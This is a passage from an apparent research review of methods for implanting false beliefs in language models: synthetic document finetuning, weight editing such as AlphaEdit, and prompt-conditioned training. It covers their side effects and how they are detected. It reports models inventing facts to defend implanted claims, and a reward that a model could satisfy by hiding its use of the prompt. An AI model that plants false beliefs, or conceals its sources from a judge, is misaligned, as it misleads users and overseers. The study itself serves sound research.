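Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief. Two months later they found that a bug had inflated this effect. The program had not given the universe context to the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted that context, and revision had corrected them. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

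To separate the effects of consistency, directness and realism, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contained contradictions, vague references to the claim and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude revise them with different aims. Making the documents consistent with the universe context strengthened belief substantially, as did stating the claim more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

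The apparent credibility of the sources had almost no effect. The documents implanted the claims equally well whether the people and institutions in them were all real and well known, all invented, or removed. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

The training formula may explain why credibility mattered so little. Identifying a source lowers the loss only when sources differ in what they say, as Stahl's followers and modern chemists do. In these corpora all the sources agree, so a source's name doesn't help predict which law will follow. This may also explain why the original Llama could rate many of the documents as obviously machine-written and still learn their claims in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model would treat credible and dubious sources that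 disagree.

The variety of the documents affected results on some tests but not others. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to use the claim in related reasoning. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that training on paraphrases worked nearly as well as training on full documents when the model chose between two described worlds.

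For gravity, this suggests that repeating the formula in different words would teach a model to state the false law, while documents about satellites, tides and comets would make the model more likely to apply it to new problems. Similarly, a historical corpus with only a few old textbooks that explain a theory in similar terms may teach a model to recite the theory but not to reason with it.

### Resistance from prior knowledge

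The results by class support part of Qiu and colleagues' argument from prior knowledge. The more a claim conflicted with what the model had already learned, the harder it was to implant. Slocum and colleagues tested this directly by measuring how much probability the original model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well.

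Training on more text can overcome some of the resistance. Models usually learned the false claims from somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but their endorsement of the egregious ones kept rising with more. The egregious claims also required more distinct documents. For the claim about skipped code comments, endorsement on open questions was 80 per cent after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50 per cent after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

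The SDF results do not show false claims becoming harder to implant as models improve, although Qiu and colleagues also expected models with stronger reasoning to detect subtler conflicts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models endorsed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. The method also worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which they trained on synthetic conversations because OpenAI did not offer training on plain documents. Wang and colleagues found no clear trend across three Claude models, even though they tested only egregious claims.

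Larger models probably learn more from the same amount of finetuning, which could offset any advantage they have in noticing contradictions. But the newest models in these comparisons date from spring 2025, and AI systems have since become far better at mathematics and long reasoning. Slocum and colleagues note that current training may do little to reward models for questioning their beliefs, and that this could change.

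### From an isolated claim to a connected theory

Slocum and colleagues note that they implanted isolated factual beliefs and did not test larger, interconnected systems of belief or beliefs about values. This is the main limit of their work for the study of frameworks. A universe context gives a claim some supporting detail, but the tests mostly measure whether the model's answers agree with that claim, not whether they are all consistent with one another.

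The law of gravity would be a good place to test this. A researcher could ask the finetuned model for the length of the year on an unnamed planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth, then for the length of Neptune's year. If the model answered 16 years for the first planet, as the false law predicts, but gave the textbook figure of 165 years for Neptune, it would have learned the formula without revising what it had already learned about the solar system. If it answered about 900 years for Neptune, the false law would have overridden a fact that surely appeared many times in its training data. The researcher could then point out that astronomers have watched Neptune complete an orbit since its discovery in 1846, and see whether the model abandoned the law, denied the observation, or made up an explanation to reconcile them.

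## Editing the weights or stating the framework in the prompt

A model that has learned the inverse-cube law from synthetic documents applies it in every conversation, and teaching it a different false law takes another round of finetuning. It is quicker to overwrite a stored fact directly in the model's parameters, or to state the claim in the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. For a rejected theory, the main practical difference between these methods is whether someone can switch the framework on for some questions and off for others.

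### Replacing one stored link

Direct editing treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the subject is the tower, the relation is "is in", and the object is Paris. The editor tries to replace the object while keeping the subject and relation.

The first step is to find where the model stores the link. In a procedure called causal tracing, researchers scramble the subject so that the model loses the answer, then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which of them bring it back. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, recount that such tests pointed to a few feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. One matrix in such a layer, W, works roughly like a lookup table. The layer turns the subject and relation into a list of numbers k, called the key, and multiplies it by W to get the value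 v, which steers the model towards the object:

**W k = v**

To change the fact, the editor works out a value v₁ that leads to the new object and alters W so that the old key k₁ now produces it. ROME, a method from 2022, did this for one fact at a time. Suresh and Hariharan give a simple form of its update:

**new W = W + (v₁ − W k₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁)**

Multiplying the new matrix by k₁ gives exactly v₁, but the update also changes the result for any other key that overlaps with k₁, in proportion to the overlap. One edit may do little harm, but the effects of thousands add up. MEMIT (2023) could insert thousands of facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers, but the model's unrelated knowledge still changed as the edits accumulated.

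Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed a remedy. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then compute a projection P, which removes from any proposed change Δ the part that would act on those keys. The result is that ΔP K₀ = 0, and therefore:

**(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀**

The edited layer returns the same values as before for all the protected facts if the edit uses only directions in which the protected keys have no component. In practice there are few such directions, so the method also uses directions in which the keys have a very small component, and the protection is approximate.

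Fang and colleagues tested this with 2,000 false edits to Llama 3 8B. Afterwards, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for 98.9 per cent of the edits, compared with about 66 per cent for MEMIT and 64 per cent for ROME. It did nearly as well on paraphrases. The edits still affected closely related facts, as the score for leaving these unchanged fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent.

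Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these scores and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested gave the new object the higher probability only about half the time, which is no better than chance. GPT-J returned to 97.8 per cent after 10,000 edits, and nobody knows why. The method also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently from those it was designed for.

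A more serious problem for teaching a theory is that the edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when their probability scores were excellent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. In either case, a high score shows only that the model assigns one object a higher probability than another, which it can do without being able to explain anything.

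### The ripple problem

Suppose someone edits a language model to place Rome in France instead of Italy. Many other facts would have to change too. The Colosseum would also be in France, and the language people speak in Rome might have to change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and call such consequences *ripple effects*.

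Their benchmark of 5,000 edits tests six kinds of behaviour, four of which concern changes that ought to follow. Applied to Rome, they look like this:

- **Facts about the new object:** the president of the country that contains Rome is now the French president.
- **Facts about other subjects:** the Colosseum, which is in Rome, is now in France.
- **Other names for the subject:** the Eternal City is in France as well.
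- **Logical rules:** if Rome is in France, then anything that contains France also contains Rome.

The other two kinds check that unrelated facts stay the same. The model should still output that the Tiber flows through Rome, and that Lyon is in France even after an edit adds another city to the country.

Editing methods that reliably changed the fact itself did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better, while edits to facts about well-known subjects led to more logical errors. The simple method of stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best but still left much room for improvement.

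Later work has not solved the problem. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models did worst on questions that combine two facts and that performance falls as the number of logical steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalization as the hardest kind of ripple effect, because the model has to fit the new fact into its existing chains of reasoning.

An edit does not determine all of its ripple effects. If Rome is in France, Italy might have a new capital or a capital abroad. The false law of gravity likewise did not determine the length of Neptune's year. This is why researchers who use SDF start from a universe context.

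AlphaEdit's protection may even make ripple effects less likely. If the 100,000 protected facts include the Colosseum's location in Italy, the projection preserves that fact even when the edit moves Rome to another country. This is useful for correcting an isolated mistake. But a new theory should change many of the facts stored in the model, and the method can't distinguish facts unrelated to the edit from those that should change with it.

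### A universe context cut into single edits

Slocum and colleagues tried to get around this by editing in the consequences as well. They turned each clause of a universe context into a one-sentence claim, then had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite each claim as an edit that replaces one object with another. For the baking story, one edit changed the best temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F. They used AlphaEdit to apply all the edits for a story to Llama 3.3 70B.

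The edited models did poorly on nearly every test of belief depth. An edit often implanted one part of the story, but the parts did not combine into a belief that the model used elsewhere. When the researchers warned the edited model that it had learned something false and then asked about the vote in Kansas, it answered correctly that the amendment had failed. When they asked about finance degrees, it compared psychology with mathematics and did not mention the invented research on Fibonacci numbers.

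Part of the difficulty is the format. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit, but it doesn't identify the amendment, so the model cannot connect it to the rest of the story. Adding the missing context makes the sentence longer, and the edit then attaches the new object to that particular wording instead of to the subject. This happens because AlphaEdit takes its key from the activations at the last token of the subject, which reflect everything earlier in the sentence. Slocum and colleagues also tried many different rewrites of each claim, without consistent improvement.

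A scientific framework fits the format even less well than a news story does. An editor could link charcoal, sulphur and iron to phlogiston one at a time, but the theory's central principle, that anything combustible contains phlogiston, has no single subject to edit. Even with a hundred such links, a model would still have to infer the principle before it could apply it to magnesium. No one has tried to edit a whole historical theory into a model, but the results on much smaller stories give little reason to expect success.

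### Stating the claim in the prompt

To test prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each claim, all meant to be as convincing as possible. A system prompt is text that developers place before a conversation to guide the model. The researchers kept the prompt that worked best when the model had to choose between descriptions of the true and false worlds. Pasting the universe context into the system prompt was less effective, as was using a set of 20 sample conversations, eight of which endorsed the false claim.

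The prompted model used the claims in practical tasks and indirect reasoning about as readily as the SDF model, which had been trained on 40,000 documents. On the finance question, the two models gave almost identical answers, and both included the invented brain scans and the hedge fund's improved predictions.

The difference appeared when the models were challenged. Given the warning about false finetuning, the prompted model reported that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment and corrected its name from the invented "Value the Unborn" to the real "Value Them Both". When asked to find the error in a text with the false result, it added that 59 per cent had voted against. The model could still give the true account, and a request to look for a mistake was enough to elicit it.

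In a longer debate, the prompted model gave way more slowly. It first defended the false result by suggesting that supporters had used moderate language as a tactic. When pressed further, it conceded that the story was "problematic", but it never stated the true result. Arguing about the story's details was apparently less effective at recovering the truth than directly inviting the model to doubt the story.

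Adding the best prompt to an SDF model did not reliably strengthen its belief either. It slightly strengthened belief in subtle errors and earlier events, but considerably weakened belief in the egregious claims. Perhaps the model examines an absurd claim when the prompt states it openly, whereas a claim learned from documents comes up only when a task needs it.

In one informal test, a user told Google's Gemini that phlogiston was the foundation of modern chemistry, then asked why a candle goes out under a glass jar and forbade any mention of oxygen. Gemini complied, explaining the result by "phlogisticated air" and a "saturation principle". The test consisted of only three prompts to a single model, and the other two concerned a false law of falling bodies and a circle with four right-angled corners.

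After the circle prompt, the user asked Gemini directly whether a circle can have corners. Gemini said it cannot, and described its earlier answer as compliance with a framework it had been asked to sustain. The user did not ask a similar question about combustion, so the test shows a return to correct knowledge only for geometry. The test is also weak evidence that Gemini reasoned with phlogiston. Gemini could have recalled both the traditional explanation of the candle, that air fills up with phlogiston, and the eighteenth-century term "phlogisticated air" from a history book. The magnesium question would have been harder to answer from memory.

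### Training a model to believe a marked part of the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger combined prompting with finetuning on synthetic documents, a method they call *prompt-conditioned SDF*. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked field of its system prompt, without a new training run for each claim.

As in ordinary SDF, every training document is written as if some false claim were true, but the claim now appears in the marked field before the document. The loss covers only the document. The field varies between documents and always matches the text that follows, so a model can lower its loss by learning to rely on the field's contents, as it could with the title pages in a mixed library of old and modern chemistry.

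The main model was Qwen3-8B. Its training mixture covered 1,025 claims from a bank of about 10,000 in 31 subjects, with roughly 500 documents per claim. Some documents included true claims so that the model would not learn to associate a field with falsehood.

Sutradhar and Roger measured belief as the share of answers that acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about claims the model had not seen in training, the share was 0.09 for the original model. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 other claims and to 0.86 after training on 10,000.

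The number of documents grew along with the number of claims, so the extra training may account for some of the rise. But in a smaller experiment with 40 claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. The number of different claims seems to matter more than the number of documents per claim. If so, the model is learning a general tendency to accept the field's claims, including new ones.

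The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made the test easier, so Sutradhar and Roger also used 25 edits from the benchmark of Cohen and colleagues, such as one that makes the actor Akshay Kumar a haiku poet, and 25 false statements from another dataset. The rate on these began much lower, at about 0.16 after 100 training claims, but reached about 0.6 after 4,000.

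The model could also reason from a claim. When the field contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it calculated that the company would be 28 years old in 2023. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, it came close to models trained by ordinary SDF on only the claim in question, except where these involved events after its training data ended. In practical tasks, it cited the prompt much more often than those models did.

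Some of the tests required less than this. One claim was that a telescope had found an Earth-like planet orbiting the star Proxima Centauri, and the question was how long a probe would take to reach it at a fifth of the speed of light. The model's answer of 21.25 years depends only on the distance to the star, which the claim did not change. The answer counted as belief because the model treated the planet as real.

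### Push-back and the Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger tested how well beliefs resisted challenge by telling the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim. Across 80 false claims, the original model still held the claim at the end of 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the prompt-conditioned model. Ordinary SDF produced more resistant beliefs. Beliefs about egregious claims and recent events were again the weakest.

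Some of the defences included made-up facts. When a smaller model with the false claim about Apple was told that the company's own history page gives Cupertino in 1976, it invented a 2006 rebranding of the Cupertino headquarters and replied that this had led people to the wrong conclusion.

To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers read the model's activations with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. It estimates how a small change in a middle layer's activations would change the last layer's activations. Multiplying the middle layer's activations by the matrix of these sensitivities, called a Jacobian, and applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of words that the activations point towards, which can include words the model never writes.

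Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The original model averaged 0.53 such words just after a false claim in the marked field and 0.007 just after a true one. The prompt-conditioned model averaged about 0.01 in both cases, so by this measure it no longer registered the false claim as false.

However, a low count does not prove that the model believes a claim. The training also reduced the count for false statements outside the marked field, from 1.74 in the original model to a little over 0.3, so the low count inside the field may partly reflect a general weakening of the signal. The count also did not predict which claims the prompt-conditioned model would defend under push-back; the correlation was close to zero. A model can evidently abandon a claim that it showed no internal sign of doubting, perhaps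 because it defers to a user who cites authorities.

### Rewarding the model for not citing its source

The prompt-conditioned model sometimes wrote that "the provided facts state" something, which suggests that it was following an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove such references with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the field or the prompt, including in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

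The model can earn that reward either by coming to treat the claim as its own knowledge or by still following the prompt but no longer mentioning it. Both look the same to the judge that assigns the reward and in the belief measure, which uses the same criterion. A higher score after this training could therefore mean only that the model had learned to avoid what the judge penalizes.

The failed attempts show that a belief score can be high without measuring what it is meant to measure. In one run at a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning. An earlier version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. With that reward, belief reached 0.95, but 78 to 93 per cent of the believing answers to direct questions cited the prompt.

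In the final version, the researchers rewarded the model for matching the original model's answers on ordinary questions, which helped preserve its reasoning. They also measured belief mainly with types of questions not used in the reward. The share of claims that the model maintained under push-back rose from 47 to 55 per cent. This is better evidence than the drop in citations because the reward did not include push-back, but the gain is small.

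### Switching a framework on and off

An engineer can undo these changes by restoring the matrix that an edit altered or removing the correction that LoRA added during SDF, but the result is a different model. Compartmentalization requires the same model to use the framework in one context and its ordinary knowledge in the next. Of these methods, only the two that put the claim in the prompt are designed for that.

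A framework stated in a plain prompt can be removed more reliably than one edited into the weights, because the prompt never changed the model's parameters. But a sceptical question can also make the model drop the framework. That would be a failure for someone testing whether a model believes phlogiston theory, but an advantage for a history teacher who wants a model to reason like Stahl and then discuss where Stahl went wrong.

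Prompt-conditioned SDF makes the framework harder to dislodge, but the model must also be trained not to apply it when the prompt doesn't call for it. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on documents alone, the model endorsed false claims at a rate of 0.56 even with no marked field in the prompt. Every training text had followed a filled field, so training never penalized endorsing the claims without one. They therefore added ordinary questions with the field missing, empty or irrelevant, paired with the original model's answers. They also chose the lowest of three learning rates, because the two higher ones raised belief without the field. The resulting model kept more of its ability to tell real things from invented ones than ordinary SDF models did.

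A single sentence in the field contains much less than a theory does. When the researchers replaced it with a news article or policy document about the same claim, Qwen3-8B cited its source more often, and the belief rate fell from 0.77 to about 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to at least 0.69, though the doubts about such training apply here. A summary of phlogiston theory would be at least as long as such a document and would contain many claims for the model to keep consistent.

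It may also be harder to get larger models to treat a claim in the prompt as fact. A version with 27 billion parameters acted on unseen claims about 90 per cent of the time, but before reinforcement learning it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. It usually attributed the claim to the prompt, as the prompted Llama did in the Kansas example.

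## What false documents do to the rest of a model's knowledge

Someone who learns that astronomers have found a new planet should also expect new astronomy textbooks, but has no reason to change their mind about where the Great Wall of China is. Similarly, when a model is trained on documents that make a false claim, some of its other answers should change, because the claim makes them more or less likely to be true. Changes that the claim doesn't justify are leakage.

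It is sometimes hard to separate reasonable changes in a model's other knowledge from damage to it. A model that learned an inverse-cube law of gravity might become less confident about the rest of physics, and that could be reasonable, since the textbooks would have been wrong about gravity. But that error would not justify lower confidence about the location of the Great Wall.

### Neighbouring beliefs in two sizes of model

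*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looked for both kinds of change in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each finetuned copy learned one false claim by SDF. The claims were a set of wrong instructions for baking cakes (40,000 documents), the 2024 discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II (60,000), and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where in the world one is (80,000).

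For each claim, the researcher used a language model to write 20 related statements that the claim would make more likely but not certain, 20 negations of such statements, and 20 unrelated statements. One statement related to the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. An unrelated statement was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. A truth probe trained on Spanish–English translations then scored every statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true), before and after finetuning.

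| False claim | Parameters | Change for the claim itself | Change for related statements | Change for their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics by location | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
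| Mathematics by location | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Scores for related statements rose for all three claims in the smaller model, but rose clearly only for the claim about mathematics in the larger one. The smaller model's scores for unrelated statements also shifted, while the larger model's stayed mostly stable. The wider spread in the smaller model may therefore result from less precise learning as well as better inference.

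Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the much larger Llama that Slocum and colleagues finetuned did apply the false claims it was trained on in related tasks. The two tests also measure different things, since a model that writes out an answer can work out a consequence as it goes, even if its activations did not represent that consequence as true beforehand.

The false claim about a dwarf planet shows a weakness of the probe. Before any finetuning, the probe scored the claim at 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one, although neither model could have read about the planet, because it doesn't exist. The scores probably reflected how plausible the sentence sounded.

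The researcher also found that related statements with low initial scores rose the most, and negations with high initial scores fell the most. Some of this is unavoidable, because a score near 0 has little room to fall and a score near 1 has little room to rise. But the unrelated statements had the same limits and showed no such pattern, so the limits cannot be the whole explanation. Slocum and colleagues found that models resist implausible claims, but they measured whether a model ended up endorsing a claim, not how far its score moved, so the two findings are compatible.

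### True and false statements move closer together

The researcher looked for leakage by scoring 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". For comparison, the researcher finetuned the larger model on three other datasets of 80,000 examples each, none designed to teach a false claim. The table gives the larger model's average scores.

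| Finetuning data | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False: cake baking | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False: dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False: mathematics by location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Dialogues about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

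The researcher concludes that false facts specifically make true and false statements harder to separate. The two sets of conversations support this, but the mathematics problems do not, because they narrowed the gap by 0.13, more than the false documents about cakes did. The researcher suggests that the unfamiliar subject matter may be responsible, which could also explain the effect of the synthetic documents. The gap in this model also narrowed more as the number of false documents rose from 40,000 to 80,000, so the amount of training may matter too. In the smaller model, the gap shrank by between 0.07 and 0.10, with no consistent relation to the number of documents.

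The larger model showed almost no sign of accepting unrelated falsehoods: its scores for false statements stayed low, though its scores for true statements fell somewhat. In the smaller model, scores for false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18, while those for true statements stayed above 0.9.

A smaller gap between averages does not mean that the model confuses true statements with false ones, because with averages of 0.70 and 0.03, nearly every statement could still be on the correct side of 0.5. The gap could also have shrunk because the old probes no longer suited the finetuned model, so the researcher fitted new ones after finetuning. The gap was still smaller, and the new probes pointed in nearly the same direction as the old ones. The activations themselves therefore probably changed, but only testing the model with questions could show whether its answers became less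 accurate.

### Telling real minerals from invented ones

The real-or-fictional test comes closer to behaviour because it uses the model's own next word. Sutradhar and Roger took it from *Grafting* (2026), by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues. The model reads "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is", and the test compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

**p(e) = P("real") / [P("real") + P("fictional")]**

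If a model gives "real" a probability of 0.02 and "fictional" 0.78 for orrenite, an invented mineral, then p is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025. For olivine, a real mineral, the probabilities might be 0.76 and 0.04, which makes p 0.95. The separation for this pair is the difference between the two scores, 0.925. Sutradhar and Roger averaged the separation over 24 pairs, each matched by type, and over nine versions of the prompt. They also used a second set of 24 pairs, such as Hogwarts and Eton College, in which the fictional name is famous.

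| Entities | Model | Separation | Average p, real | Average p, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Original Qwen3-8B | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Invented | Ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.620 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Invented | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.842 | 0.958 | 0.116 |
| Famous fiction | Original Qwen3-8B | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| Famous fiction | Ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.063 |
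| Famous fiction | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.009 |

The finetuned models were as confident about real things as the original. They lost separation because they became more likely to accept names they had never seen. This change was largest in the ordinary SDF models, although each had trained on documents about only one false fact. All the models still recognized most famous fiction. The loss of separation is less certain for the prompt-conditioned model, because its confidence interval overlaps the original model's.

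A likely explanation is that the synthetic documents confidently describe researchers, institutions and discoveries that the model has never encountered. It may learn from them that an unfamiliar name usually belongs to something real. If so, true documents about obscure minerals could have the same effect, and falsehood is not strictly the cause.

Sutradhar and Roger subtract one average from the other partly to cancel any general preference for the word "real". This can't cancel the preference completely, because the scores for real things were already close to 1 and had little room to rise. As a result, a model that had merely become more inclined to write "real" in this sentence would also lose separation.

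Measurements with the Jacobian lens suggest that the change went beyond the models' choice of words. Models that had learned one false fact by SDF averaged 0.32 falsity words when reading the false facts taught to other models, compared with 0.53 for the original model. They evidently still represented these claims as false, but less strongly.

Every model scored about as well as the original on the three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning that Sutradhar and Roger ran, so a developer who checked only such benchmarks would have missed the change.

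### Why implanted facts appear in unrelated answers

Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic documents often brought up the implanted topic when the original model would not. For example, one model had learned a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When the researchers asked it to help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it wrote a scene in which a character reviews the drug's trial results. They counted every mention of the topic, whether or not the model stated the false version.

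The researchers also told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked them to identify it. The models sometimes named the right topic, but did so about as often when told the information was true. A correct answer therefore shows that the topic is unusually prominent in the model, but is not evidence that the model recognizes the claim as false.

As with the imagined phlogiston textbooks, a model trained only on documents about Relyvrio can lower its loss by predicting the drug everywhere. If half the documents are ordinary web pages, the model's best prediction at the start of a text is a one-half probability that the text is about the drug. The tag at the top of every synthetic document removes this uncertainty, so the model can predict Relyvrio after the tag and ordinary text everywhere else, including in conversations, where users never type the tag. Leaving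 the tag out of the loss keeps the model from learning to write it.

The results match this reasoning. Adding an equal number of web pages reduced the unprompted mentions, and the tag reduced them further. With both, the models could almost never identify what they had learned, though they still mentioned the topic slightly more often than the original model did. Training on fewer documents also helped, but it weakened belief in the claim. Penalizing the model for departing from the original's predictions on web text worked only with a very heavy penalty, and even then less well than the tag.

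The finetuned models still endorsed the claim in ordinary conversations, although by the same reasoning they could have confined it to tagged text, because nothing in the other half of the corpus required it. The tag and web pages barely weakened their belief. The tag evidently affects when a model brings up a topic much more than how it answers questions about it. The same might be true of a rejected theory, so a model that never mentions phlogiston unprompted could still use it when asked about rust.

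Whether researchers suppress the mentions depends on what they need. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training with the same masked tag and an equal share of ordinary text. In *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, researchers at Apollo Research report dropping the tag, and in some experiments the web text too, because they wanted the implanted information to be more prominent. Their models could recall it when asked directly but often failed to use it in tasks.

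### Traces of the training topic on random web pages

A finetuned model's activations can reveal its training topic even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 random web texts to models before and after finetuning. For each of the first five token positions, they computed the average change in a middle layer:

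**δ = average of (activation after finetuning − activation before finetuning)**

They then used one tool to translate δ into a list of words, and 20 to 80 per cent of the top words related to the finetuning topic. They also added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When they did this to a model trained on false baking advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

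These traces helped GPT-5 work out what the finetuned models had been trained on. When it had the traces and could ask a model up to five questions, it identified at least the general subject for 91 per cent of the models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

Training can leave such traces without teaching a model anything false. Of the 33 models in the study, 20 had learned false facts by SDF. The others included models trained to give hints about a secret word in a guessing game, and one that developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. Their activations also revealed the topic.

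Minder and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted, meaning that they had learned a pattern that helped them predict the finetuning documents but no other text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. All three models tested then became worse at predicting the finetuning documents. Two also became better at predicting ordinary web pages, as expected if they had overfitted. The third model's activations had changed so much that its result on web pages was inconclusive.

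Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace. Adding just 4,000 web pages to the 40,000 synthetic documents weakened it substantially. With 40,000 web pages added, GPT-5's descriptions scored, on average, no higher than the grade for naming the general subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama of Slocum and colleagues lost little belief when trained on an equal mixture, so this loss may be smaller for large models.

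### Falsehood and narrow training

Narrow training best explains the traces and the unprompted mentions. Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after conversational training on many subjects.

Other side effects come from the format of the documents, which would be the same if their contents were true. The Apollo researchers found that some finetuned models failed to end their answers and trailed off into random text. This happened in 2 to 10 per cent of answers from gpt-oss-120b, but almost never with Kimi K2.5. The researchers suspect that training on documents that lack the format of a conversation made the models less likely to produce the marker that ends a reply. Some of their models also scored lower on tests of general knowledge and of following instructions.

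*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that narrow training on factually defensible material also changed a model's views on unrelated subjects.

The effects on truth scores and on invented names are the most likely to depend on the documents being false, but the comparisons so far cannot establish that they do. Travel dialogues differ from synthetic documents in style, length and subject as well as in truth. A better control would be synthetic documents written by the same model in the same style, but about true things the finetuned model did not know. Slocum and colleagues implanted true claims in this way for their adversarial probe, but did not use them to measure damage to other knowledge. If the true documents made an invented name like orrenite seem just as real, then falsehood would not be the cause of that effect.

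The same problem affects De Bernardis's experiment with old astronomy. The finetuning texts were narrow as well as false about the cosmos, and Qwen mainly changed by using the old framework more often. Narrow training on any subject might have had a similar effect. De Bernardis could test this by finetuning another copy on old geometry books, most of whose content is still correct. If that copy began using geometry much more often in its answers, the return of epicycles in Qwen's answers would be weak evidence of how models treat rejected theories in particular.

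### Reversing an implanted belief

There is little evidence on whether further training can undo these changes. Slocum and colleagues challenged their models with arguments and search results, but did not retrain them on correct information. A developer can remove the LoRA adapter only if it has not been merged into the model's other parameters.

One informal report suggests that ordinary training after exposure to false documents may restore a model's general abilities without removing the implanted claim. In a comment on the Apollo researchers' post, a member of another team describes training Nemotron 3 120B on synthetic documents before its conversational training instead of after it. The commenter says, without giving figures, that the finished model acted on the implanted information but was as capable as a version that had never seen it.

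A proper test would finetune the inverse-cube model on documents that state the correct law, then ask it about gravity and repeat the whole range of tests. The model might go back to the inverse-square law but still treat orrenite as a real mineral.

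## When documents that only describe something change what a model does

Most of the tests so far compared a model's answers with a claim it had learned. Learning a claim can also change how a model acts, even if no training document shows the action. This matters especially when the documents describe AI systems or their users, because the changes could affect how a model treats people.

### A chatbot that answers in German

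*Out-of-context reasoning* means using information learned in training that the prompt neither states nor refers to. Much of the research on it goes back to *Taken out of context* (2023) by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues. They finetuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then gave the model the name Pangolin and a question in English. To succeed, the model had to recall that Pangolin answers in German and answer in German itself.

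GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed to perform the described tasks after training on hundreds of copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. After training on 300 paraphrases instead, it performed the right task 17 per cent of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots, compared with about 2 per cent before training. Even small models learned to repeat a description when asked, but they were worse at acting on it.

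In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that makes Pangolin, and a separate document linked the company to the chatbot. The best model averaged 9 per cent. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 answered most of the German chatbot's questions in German, which it could hardly have done without connecting the two documents.

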